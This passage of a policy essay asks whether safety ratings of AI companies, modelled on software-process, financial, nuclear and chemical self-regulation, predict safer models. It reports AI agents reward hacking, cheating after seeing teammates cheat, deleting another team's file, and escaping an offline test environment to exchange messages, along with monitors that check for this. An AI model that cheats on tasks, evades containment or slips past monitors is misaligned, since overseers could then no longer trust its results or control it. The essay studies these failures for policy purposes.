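The largest figures come from some of the least reliable data, so a consortium shouldn't promise its members anything like a 90 percent reduction in defects.

*Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods* (Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, 1996) gives more detail about a survey of 138 people in 56 organisations, all of which had had a CMM assessment one to three years earlier. At level 3, where a firm has a standard process, 80 percent of respondents said their organisation was good or excellent at meeting schedules, compared with 39 percent at level 1, where work is ad hoc. For staff morale, the figures were 60 and 23 percent.

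These are large differences, and 83 percent of the people who received a questionnaire returned it. But the respondents were rating their own organisations and probably knew what level those organisations had reached. Someone who has spent two years getting to level 3 may want to believe that it helped. The researchers guarded against this by asking managers and developers as well as the staff in charge of process improvement, and found no consistent differences between the groups' answers.

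Company records avoid some of these problems. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, studied 30 software products from one large IT firm. Products made at higher process maturity had better quality. The extra discipline took effort, but it saved more effort than it took because there were fewer defects to repair. For example, if code reviews add 10 weeks of work to a project and prevent 15 weeks of repairs, the project takes 5 fewer weeks of work overall.

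The most useful of these studies for AI is about serious failures. In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) analysed 7,545 defects from a firm that rose from CMM level 1 to level 5 over the twenty years it spent building an inventory system of 7.7 million lines. At higher levels, a defect was significantly less likely to be severe, that is, to crash the system or make an important function fail. The benefit was greater for large or complex software and smaller when the requirements were unclear.

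The researchers measured the chance that a known defect was severe, which can fall even if the number of severe defects doesn't. Suppose a firm finds 100 defects, 20 of them severe, then improves its reviews and finds 200, 20 of them severe. The severe share has halved, but the number of severe defects found is the same. This is less of a worry for defects that appear after the software is in use, which the researchers analysed separately.

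Harter and colleagues also describe a less encouraging case at Hewlett-Packard, which set out to cut both its rate of defects after release and its number of serious defects to a tenth of their starting levels. After nine years, the overall rate had fallen to a sixth, but the number of serious defects only to two-fifths. An AI company could likewise reduce minor faults quickly and those that could cause a catastrophe much more slowly.

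Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects from four organisations, all at level 5. Most factors that researchers had expected to affect effort, quality and speed mattered less in these projects. This suggests that mature processes make results more predictable, but the study included no lower-level projects for comparison.

### Good firms, good grades and contracts

A company with excellent engineers may write good software and also get a good grade easily. The grade would then predict quality without causing it. In an invented example with 100 firms, each firm's defects depend only on its engineers.

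| | Firms at level 3 | Firms at lower levels |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with excellent engineers (2 defects per 1,000 lines) | 40 | 10 |
| Firms with ordinary engineers (6 defects per 1,000 lines) | 10 | 40 |
| Average defects per 1,000 lines | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The level 3 firms have 46 percent fewer defects, although the process makes no difference. A customer could still use the grade to choose a supplier, but an industry that required every firm to reach level 3 would gain nothing.

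The requirement would also make a firm's grade useless to the customer. Suppose the other 50 firms hire consultants, write the necessary documents and pass. All 100 firms are now at level 3, and they average 4 defects per 1,000 lines, the same as the industry did before. This matters because the US Navy and Air Force were using assessment scores to award contracts by the mid-1990s, when much of the evidence was still missing.

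Following one firm over time, as Harter and colleagues did in 2011, rules out permanent differences between firms as the explanation for its improvement. But programming tools and the firm's knowledge of its own system probably also improved over the twenty years studied, and what worked there might not work elsewhere.

Most of the studies also used convenience samples, meaning organisations that were easy to reach. Case studies lean towards success, since few companies publicise a failed improvement programme. Organisations at low levels often don't count their defects, so studies that rely on such counts have to leave them out. This creates a bias in the other direction, because a real difference between good and bad processes is harder to see without the worst performers.

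El Emam and Goldenson seem right to conclude that better processes are associated with better performance, but that none of the studies they reviewed establishes that one causes the other. Later studies of individual firms make a causal effect more likely, particularly for large and complex projects, but they don't show how much a typical firm would gain from being made to improve its grade.

### What companies got from ISO 9001

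ISO 9001 is a general standard for quality management, and an auditor certifies that a company meets it. By 1996, a company needed the certificate to do business in many European countries. El Emam and Goldenson summarise several surveys of what companies thought they had gained:

- In a British survey, 75 percent of 340 certified companies thought certification had improved their product or service.
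- In a survey with 620 responses from the United States and Canada, 32 percent named better documentation as the most important internal benefit, and 9 percent named efficiency or productivity.
- In a survey of 45 software organisations, 23 percent said the greatest benefit was more reliable products, and 22 percent said it was marketing.

The last two percentages each represent about ten organisations, so the certificate was about as useful for selling software as for making it reliable. The surveys are weaker evidence than the studies of defects because they measured the opinions of companies that had already paid for certification, and did not compare their products with those of similar uncertified companies.

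### Why a disciplined process may not give a safe model

Ordinary software follows its code, so when the invented firm Hazel finds a fault in its pump software, an engineer can trace it to particular lines and change them. An AI model learns its behaviour in training, and if Alder-3 cheats, there may be no line of code to correct. Alder could keep perfect records, review every change and get the right signatures, and still produce a model that cheats. A good process would help Alder notice the cheating and hold the model back, but wouldn't give its engineers a way to stop it.

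Alder's requirements are also much less clear than Hazel's. Hazel's customer can specify the pressure at which a pump must shut off, but nobody can fully specify what Alder wants, which is a model that helps people without doing anything they would object to. If the 2011 result on unclear requirements carries over to AI, good processes will help least with this kind of goal.

Process ratings are more likely to predict failures of containment and security than to predict a model's tendency to cheat. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that should have been offline. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. An assessor could have checked how OpenAI sealed off the environment and who was watching it.

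Unlike the CMM, AI frameworks usually require tests of each model too. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers one model and includes tests by outsiders. Test results can differ between models under the same framework. The danger is that customers will treat a company's good rating as a good rating for everything it sells.

### Two Google models in Gray Swan's test

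Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched a public record of its results on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score or finish a task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

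Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's rate as the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others that Faisal reports.

| Company | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
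| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Google DeepMind released both models while version 3.1 of its safety framework was in force, so a rating based on that document would have been the same for both and would not have shown customers the difference.

But the two models also differ in age and type. Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) describes it as a "workhorse" model that costs far less than many large ones. Neon appeared eleven weeks later and belongs to a newer generation. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google presents it as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. The gap could come from size, generation, training methods or a deliberate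 effort to reduce cheating between September and November.

Hydrogen is a closer match for Neon, since Gray Swan dates their releases only six days apart. Hydrogen still cheated more than twice as often as Neon. The margins of error are wide, so small gaps between models may be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

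The company seems to matter as well. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. They also scored highest under all four headings when SaferAI rated twelve companies' frameworks. We would expect this if good frameworks led to better models, but both companies also have a lot of money and very good researchers, so they could be like the firms with excellent engineers in the earlier example.

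Gray Swan's results also depend on the type of test. When the company tested whether hidden instructions in a document or web page could hijack an agent, Google's newest models were among the best. A low cheating rate is therefore no guarantee of safety in general. (Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.)

The same model can also behave differently when it works with other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 percent cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent cheated. A test of Alder-3 working alone could badly underestimate how often it would cheat in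 a team.

### AILuminate and common product tests

An alternative to grading companies is to give every model the same test. MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for comparing the speed of AI hardware, released such a test, AILuminate, in December 2024. It covers 12 kinds of harmful chatbot answers, including help with violent crimes or weapons of mass destruction, encouragement of self-harm, hate speech and breaches of privacy.

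The official test gives a chatbot thousands of secret prompts, and other AI models judge whether each answer breaks the rules. The grade depends mostly on how the chatbot compares with a reference system made from small, openly available models. The last column shows what the grades would mean if the reference system gave bad answers to 2 percent of prompts (an invented figure).

| Grade | Rule | Bad answers allowed in this example |
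|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% bad answers | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | Below 1% |
| Good | From half to one and a half times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Above 6% |

Buyers can understand these grades easily, and they apply to a particular system rather than to its maker. But a grade can change even if the system stays the same. A chatbot with 1.6 percent bad answers is "good" in this example. If MLCommons later chose a better reference system, with 1 percent bad answers, the same chatbot would be only "fair".

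The original AILuminate test used single questions, not long conversations or agent tasks. It also measured what a chatbot would say, not what it could do with hacking tools. Alder-3 could refuse nearly every harmful request and be rated "excellent", yet still take over the simulated network in 14 of 50 runs. AILuminate therefore can't replace the capability tests in a safety framework.

The first release graded about a dozen systems, including models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. MLCommons has since added a French version and a draft test of how well systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards. But the grades are still voluntary, and California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Code of Practice don't require them, so AILuminate lacks the kind of customer that made the CMM hard for contractors to ignore.

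If more buyers asked for a grade, companies would have more reason to train for the test. Suppose Alder trains its chatbot on thousands of questions in the style of AILuminate, and its rate of bad answers falls from 4 to 0.5 percent. The chatbot might still give as much dangerous help as before to someone who spreads a request over ten messages. Because the test prompts are secret, Alder can't teach the chatbot the exact answers, but it can still train it on similar questions. The consortium would have to keep changing the style of the questions as well as the questions themselves.

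Another weakness of agent tests is that the agents may cheat. NIST, the US standards agency, describes cases in which an agent solved a task with information that the testers hadn't meant it to have. If an agent finds the solution online, for example, its score can exaggerate its skill. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, uses an AI monitor to check agents' reasoning and actions for cheating. It treats the results as minimum figures for cheating because the monitor may miss some cases. A shared test therefore needs people or systems to check how a model got its score.

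### How to test an AI framework

To find out whether framework scores predict safer systems, researchers could do the following:

1. Have several independent teams score each company's framework and the evidence that the company follows it, before the company releases its next models.
2. Have a separate group, which doesn't know the scores, run the same secret tests on those models.
3. Record serious incidents for a year or more after release, along with how much people used each model.
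4. Compare models of similar size, ability and date, and check whether a company's models improve after its score does.

The small number of companies makes it hard to tell whether scores predict safety. With twelve companies, the correlation between the two would have to be about 0.58 or higher for the usual statistical test to distinguish it from chance. With 50 companies, 0.28 would be enough. Testing ten models from each company would give a better estimate of how safe its models are, but there would still be only twelve companies to compare.

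Incident data is growing, but isn't yet good enough to test whether good assessment results predict good products. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and its AI classifier rated 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and more detailed, but it leaves out some of the cheating METR found in its own tests.

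Neither collection gives an incident rate. If one model has 300 reports from 100 million sessions and another has 60 from 10 million, the second has fewer reports but twice the rate (6 per million rather than 3). Careful companies may also find and report more of their incidents, which would make them look worse than careless ones. To correct for this, researchers would have to estimate how many incidents each company misses, perhaps by having outsiders check a random sample of its records.

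Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the framework made the models safer. Since each company releases several models a year, a consortium could test this by randomly assigning half of each company's lower-risk models to the full shared assessment before release and the other half to the company's usual checks. If the first group then did better on secret tests and in use, the assessment would be the likely reason. It would be irresponsible to include the most dangerous models, since half of them would miss the fuller assessment, so the trial would provide only indirect evidence about the models that matter most.

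## Who should set and enforce a common standard

Companies would have to volunteer for such a trial, and a company whose models did badly could withdraw. Any shared framework that depends on consent has this problem. Many people who want a common standard therefore think a government should set it, or at least have the power to enforce it.

### The case for public authority

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, both sit on the board of an industry standards body, and its assessors find that Birch released a model without the required tests. Alder has good reasons to favor a light penalty. The next finding may be about Alder, and Birch, which pays part of the body's budget, could leave if the penalty were severe.

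The members might also agree on too low a minimum, even if they all intended to keep to it. In an invented example, releasing Alder-3 would earn Alder $500 million, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice the profit. But Alder is worth only $100 billion and can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $100 million and its expected net gain is $400 million. If Birch and Cedar face similar sums, a board made up of all three could vote in good faith for a rule that allows the release, while the people who would bear the other $900 million of expected damage have no vote.

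A law also covers companies that would rather not join. In Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, Wheeler and Levin call for enforceable standards that apply to everyone, to prevent a race to the bottom. But a national law does not cover everyone either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of Parliament, notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, beyond the reach of British law.

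The committee's main argument is that only a government that answers to Parliament can legitimately decide which risks society should accept. Setting Alder's limit of ten failures in 1,000 is partly a technical matter, but it also means deciding how much danger strangers should live with, and engineers have no special claim to make that decision.

### What supporters of public authority proposed in 2026

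On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and nineteen other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking that the government, "not AI companies", set the standards. The groups range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes the positions of two senators, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing.

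| Who | What they want |
|---|---|
| The twenty organisations | Binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits, with states free to add stricter rules |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | A pause until a new cabinet agency is in place |
| Senate Majority Leader John Thune | An office that can block a model's release |
| Senate negotiators | A duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, with federal law overriding state AI laws |
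| The British committee | Remedies for ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to models, verify safety claims independently or halt deployment |

Under the duty of care, the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Supporters of public authority disagree about state AI laws. The negotiators would override them, but the twenty organisations told Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

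Several policy writers hold similar views. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) say that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler wants to ensure that companies' decisions serve the public interest. Steele (2026) is milder in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* and would accept an industry body as part of the system, but never the whole.

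### Speed, expertise and deadlock

Supporters of an industry body reply that governments are too slow. Albergotti (2026) writes in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that even when AI laws pass fairly quickly, they become outdated almost immediately.

Some also doubt that governments know enough to set and enforce a standard. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), thinks existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting AI risks or judging companies' safeguards. Skilled people also change jobs. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, one has since joined Anthropic and another OpenAI, though a third went to California's Office of Emergency Services.

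Politics also affects who can set a standard. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). During an earlier fight over a Californian bill, CEPA's *A high voltage vision to regulate AI* had suggested that self-regulation might be politically acceptable where a new regulator was not. City Journal likewise called self-regulation the path most likely to produce sensible measures.

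Gadinis also worries that an AI regulator might not be independent. He says that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. The president could therefore fire the head of an AI regulator at will. Trump had just written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

The argument from expertise is weaker than it looks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards when OpenAI gave it the model before launch. Governments can hire experts if they pay for them. Expertise is also needed mostly to write and run the tests, and an industry body could do that while a public body kept the power to enforce the results. Deadlock in Congress is the better argument for now, because a weak standard in January may be worth more than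 a strong one that never passes. But a new Congress takes office in January 2027, so the companies can't be sure the deadlock will last.

### FINRA and the power to close a firm

FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that Hassabis wants to copy, shows how much an industry-run body can do. It has a budget of more than $1 billion a year, and brokers that sell securities to the public generally have to belong. It can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

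In 2021, FINRA used its enforcement powers to order the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, the largest penalty in FINRA's history at the time, for misleading customers and for outages that locked them out of their accounts.

The results are mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Around half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found work in the industry within a year. FINRA's public records made this study possible, which is a point in its favour, but the records evidently don't keep all offenders out of the industry.

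FINRA also missed one of the largest frauds of its time. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources told its predecessor that Allen Stanford's certificates of deposit might be fraudulent. It did little, partly because its staff doubted that they had authority over the certificates. The SEC, the public supervisor, had suspected Stanford since 1997 but didn't stop him until 2009. An AI body could have similar doubts about its authority if its rules covered only released models and the danger came from one that a company used only internally.

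American courts are also wary of letting a private body wield government power without supervision. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If Congress gave an AI standards body the power to keep models off the market, a government agency would probably need to be able to review its decisions.

### INPO after Three Mile Island

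American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every operator of a commercial nuclear plant belongs to INPO and pays dues. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 (best) to 5.

INPO can't fine anyone, so it relies first on embarrassment. Its leaders discuss the grades in front of the industry's chief executives. The operators' insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the backstop to both, since it can shut a plant.

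In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees (1994) describes how much the last of these mattered. INPO had pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve for years, with little success. In March 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the two top executives left. Peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom once the regulator had shown that it would close the plant.

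Nuclear plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. According to the US Energy Information Administration, they produced 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. Unplanned shutdowns lower this figure, so it partly reflects how well companies run their plants, but it doesn't measure safety directly. Nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period.

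INPO has also had failures. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant while the hole was growing.

The electricity companies that founded INPO had a reason to cooperate on safety, because an accident at one nuclear plant could have turned the public against all of them. Most electricity companies also had local monopolies in the 1980s, so they lost nothing by teaching each other. AI companies may share the risk of a public backlash to some extent, but they compete directly for the same customers.

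### Responsible Care without outside checks

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, also followed a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association adopted the programme in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. They reported on their own progress, and the programme did not require anyone outside the industry to check their reports.

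*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using federal data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox measured each plant's emissions against the amount expected for its size and type of business, weighting more toxic chemicals more heavily. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

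In a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

But the same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that the programme reduced their likelihood by 69 percent. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If this pattern holds in AI, voluntary rules will do more to stop AI agents from damaging their own company's systems than to stop criminals from using a model against strangers.

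In the mid-2000s, the association began to require outside certification.

### What the stronger bodies had in common

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in its first years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies |
| Who checks | FINRA's staff | INPO's staff and engineers from other plants | Each company checks itself |
| What a bad performer can lose | Money, or its right to deal with the public | Its reputation among peers, and cheaper insurance | Very little |
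| Who can step in | SEC | NRC | Nobody with special responsibility for the programme |
| What happened | Large fines, but many repeat offenders | Much more reliable plants, with no comparison group | Fewer accidents, but slower progress on pollution |

The industry funded all three bodies, so funding alone doesn't explain the differences. FINRA and INPO inspected their members, and a member that ignored them could lose something it needed. A regulator also backed each of them. Three cases can't show which of these features mattered most, but *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) offers some evidence. It compared four trade association programmes and found that a credible threat of expulsion could keep a programme from attracting the worst performers.

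The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have an advantage over Responsible Care in its early years, because it would certify outside auditors. But it would start without a supervising regulator, and its sanctions have not been decided. Stan reports that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

Government buyers and insurers could help an industry body enforce its standard even without a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that government buyers require audits of AI companies, with stricter requirements for uses such as defence, and that governments settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Insurers that had to pay for AI accidents would have a reason to charge Alder more if it received a bad assessment. But no insurer could cover a $1 trillion accident, so premiums would reflect only part of the risk.

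### The Software Productivity Consortium's antitrust filing

Competitors that make agreements with each other have to consider competition law. In the United States, a company harmed by an illegal agreement between competitors can normally sue for three times its losses. The risk of such lawsuits could have discouraged the defence contractors from sharing a laboratory.

Congress reduced the antitrust risk of joint research with a 1984 law, which it widened in 1993 to cover joint production. If the partners tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission who they are and what they plan to do, anyone who later brings an antitrust suit over those activities can recover only actual losses, plus interest and legal costs.

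According to the Department of Justice, the Software Productivity Consortium first filed on 21 December 1984, about ten weeks after the law took effect. It had to file again as its membership changed. In August 1994, for example, it reported that CACI had joined as a full member and three other firms had joined as small business members.

Suppose Alder and Birch build a shared test network and shut Cedar out, costing Cedar $40 million in sales. If a court found this illegal, Cedar could normally collect $120 million. With a valid filing, it could collect $40 million plus interest and costs. The filing doesn't make the agreement legal, and the government could still sue to stop it. But the law requires courts to weigh a joint research project's benefits to competition against its harms, rather than treat it as automatically illegal.

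A 2004 amendment gave similar protection to standards bodies, as long as they are open to interested parties, balance those parties' interests and allow appeals. The protection doesn't cover the companies that take part in the standards body.

The table applies these rules to agreements that AI companies might make. Its answers are probable readings of the law, because no court has ruled on such agreements.

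| Agreement | Would a filing help? |
|---|---|
| Build a common test and share research on safeguards | Probably, if the companies don't also exchange prices or sales plans without a good reason |
| Publish a common threshold for cyberattacks | It could protect a properly run standards body, but not the members |
| Refuse to sell any model that fails the test | Probably not, because the agreement restricts what members sell |
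| Pause the training of more capable models | Probably not, because the law excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research |

The Software Productivity Consortium is a good precedent for joint testing, since its members agreed to do some research together. It is a poor precedent for a pause, which is an agreement to do less research. Ordinary competition law would apply to a pause, and it is unclear whether a court would accept safety as a justification.

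Companies have legally safer ways to slow down. Each can decide alone, as OpenAI did when it paused many Astra workloads. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan, though a favourable answer wouldn't stop a private company from suing. Congress could also pass an exemption or give an agency the power to order a pause. There is a strong practical argument for government involvement, because a pause would do the most to ease competitive pressure and is the hardest measure for companies to arrange themselves. American law gives companies no protection in Europe, where they would need a separate legal basis.

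### Rules that only large companies can meet

A standards body can also use safety rules to keep competitors out. In the best-known American example, the National Fire Protection Association was about to vote in 1980 on whether its model electrical code, which many local governments adopt as law, should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and it failed by four votes. Indian Head, a plastics company, sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, to be tripled. The Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988.

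The steel companies had followed the association's rules of procedure. Opponents of plastic could also point to a real concern that it might give off toxic fumes in a fire. Such cases are hard to judge because a company can sincerely believe in a safety rule that also hurts its rivals.

AI has a similar dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose Alder and Birch write a rule that every company must monitor its users for signs of cyberattacks. Alder can comply because customers use Alder-3 through Alder's servers. Cedar publishes its weights and can't see what people do with them, so the rule would put it out of business even if its models were harmless.

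Handing the standard to a government wouldn't remove the risk of capture, because companies can capture public regulators too. In 2024, a committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that this risk was "real and growing", according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee was concerned about both open and closed developers, because each group was seeking rules that suited it. Its proposed remedies included making market competition an explicit aim of AI policy and adding safeguards against capture in the responsible ministry and the AI Safety Institute, according to Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*.

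Some extra burden on open-weight developers is fair. Alder can withdraw Alder-3 if someone finds a dangerous flaw, but Cedar can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The British MPs' report lists weak safeguards for such irreversible releases among its ten gaps. A better rule would set a limit on expected harm and let each company choose how to stay below it. Cedar could then publish a model of modest ability, but might have to hold back one as capable as Alder-3.

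Assessment costs would also weigh more heavily on small companies. If a full assessment costs $2 million, that is 0.01 percent of yearly revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $20 million. Exempting every small company would be risky, because a small company can release a dangerous model. It would be safer to require assessments based on a model's abilities and set fees based on the company's revenue. Large companies would then pay part of the cost for small ones.

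Voting rules also matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that FINRA's board must have more public members than industry ones, but critics worry that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. The three writers would go further and keep industry money out of writing the standards. AI companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate. Alder could then help build the simulated network but not pay the people who decide how many successful attacks are too many.

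This remedy seems the most useful because it addresses the decision that founders would most like to control. But it needs steady funding from a neutral source, which the Software Engineering Institute got from the Defense Department.

### A standards board that a regulator can refuse to recognise

Gadinis proposes a middle course based on accounting. In 1973, professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and they ran it as a private club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001, a new board took over. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments connected with the board, but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require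 those standards.

An AI board on this model would write the common requirements, and auditors would check each company against them. No president could fire the board's members. Gadinis thinks the companies are closer to this than they realise, because they already publish frameworks, test results and incident reports. They still lack an independent standard and an outside party to verify that they follow it.

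But Gadinis's own example shows that government pressure was essential. The club reformed to get something only the SEC could give. If every agency but the Federal Reserve now answers to the president, as he says, recognition of an AI board would depend partly on the White House. The accounting board also took almost three decades to become independent, so AI companies would have to start from its 2001 design rather than its 1973 one.

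### American testing by consent

The US government already tests AI models, but mostly by agreement with the companies that develop them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency, and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It evaluates models for risks to national security, helps develop voluntary standards and is the companies' main government contact for testing. It can't order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

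CAISI can download open-weight models, so it can examine a foreign open model more freely than a closed one made in California. In September 2025, it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested.

The institute also brought together a consortium of more than 200 organisations. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* includes statements from Amazon, METR, Apollo Research, universities and hospitals. A body this broad is harder for a few large companies to capture than one with three founders. But the consortium was set up to develop methods, and joining doesn't oblige a company to pass any test.

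Voluntary access has limits, and the British committee criticises the UK's AI Security Institute on the same grounds. The institute has no right to see a model before release and can't force a company to act when the two disagree about the model's safety.

### California's choices about verification

California has gone further by requiring companies to publish frameworks and follow them. In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors describe this partly as a way to gather evidence. Acting too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm, so the state asks companies for information that will help it write better rules later.

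Much depends on how the state carries this out. The Carnegie report picks out several choices:

- **Which companies to cover.** A wide net catches more risks but puts more small developers under rules designed for large ones.
- **How detailed a framework must be.** If Alder can write only that it "tests for cyber risks", the state has little to verify. If the state demands every figure, it may reveal secrets or make Alder reluctant to improve a test.
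- **How to sort incident reports.** Officials could miss one serious break-in among hundreds of minor faults.

The report also urges California to strengthen its supply of evaluators, because the state can't verify much without people who know how to do it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already criticized the law for lacking a strong requirement for outside verification, and said the state might enforce it only in fairly egregious cases. The idea of "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called transparency insufficient without independent verification.

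In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on assessing AI systems, according to the technology news site CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the framework a first step towards a system with more compulsory audits. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but described the laws as a step in the right direction.

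The new laws cover who may inspect but leave most of the common standard for others to set. Gadinis asks what standard the inspectors will use. An industry standard could fill that gap, which gives government and industry a reason to cooperate.

### The European code and the missing standards

The European Union has the most complete mixed system. Independent experts wrote its Code of Practice, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including AI companies. They finished in July 2025, less than a year after they began. Signing is voluntary, but complying with the AI Act is mandatory, so Meta, which refused to sign, must show in some other way that it complies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

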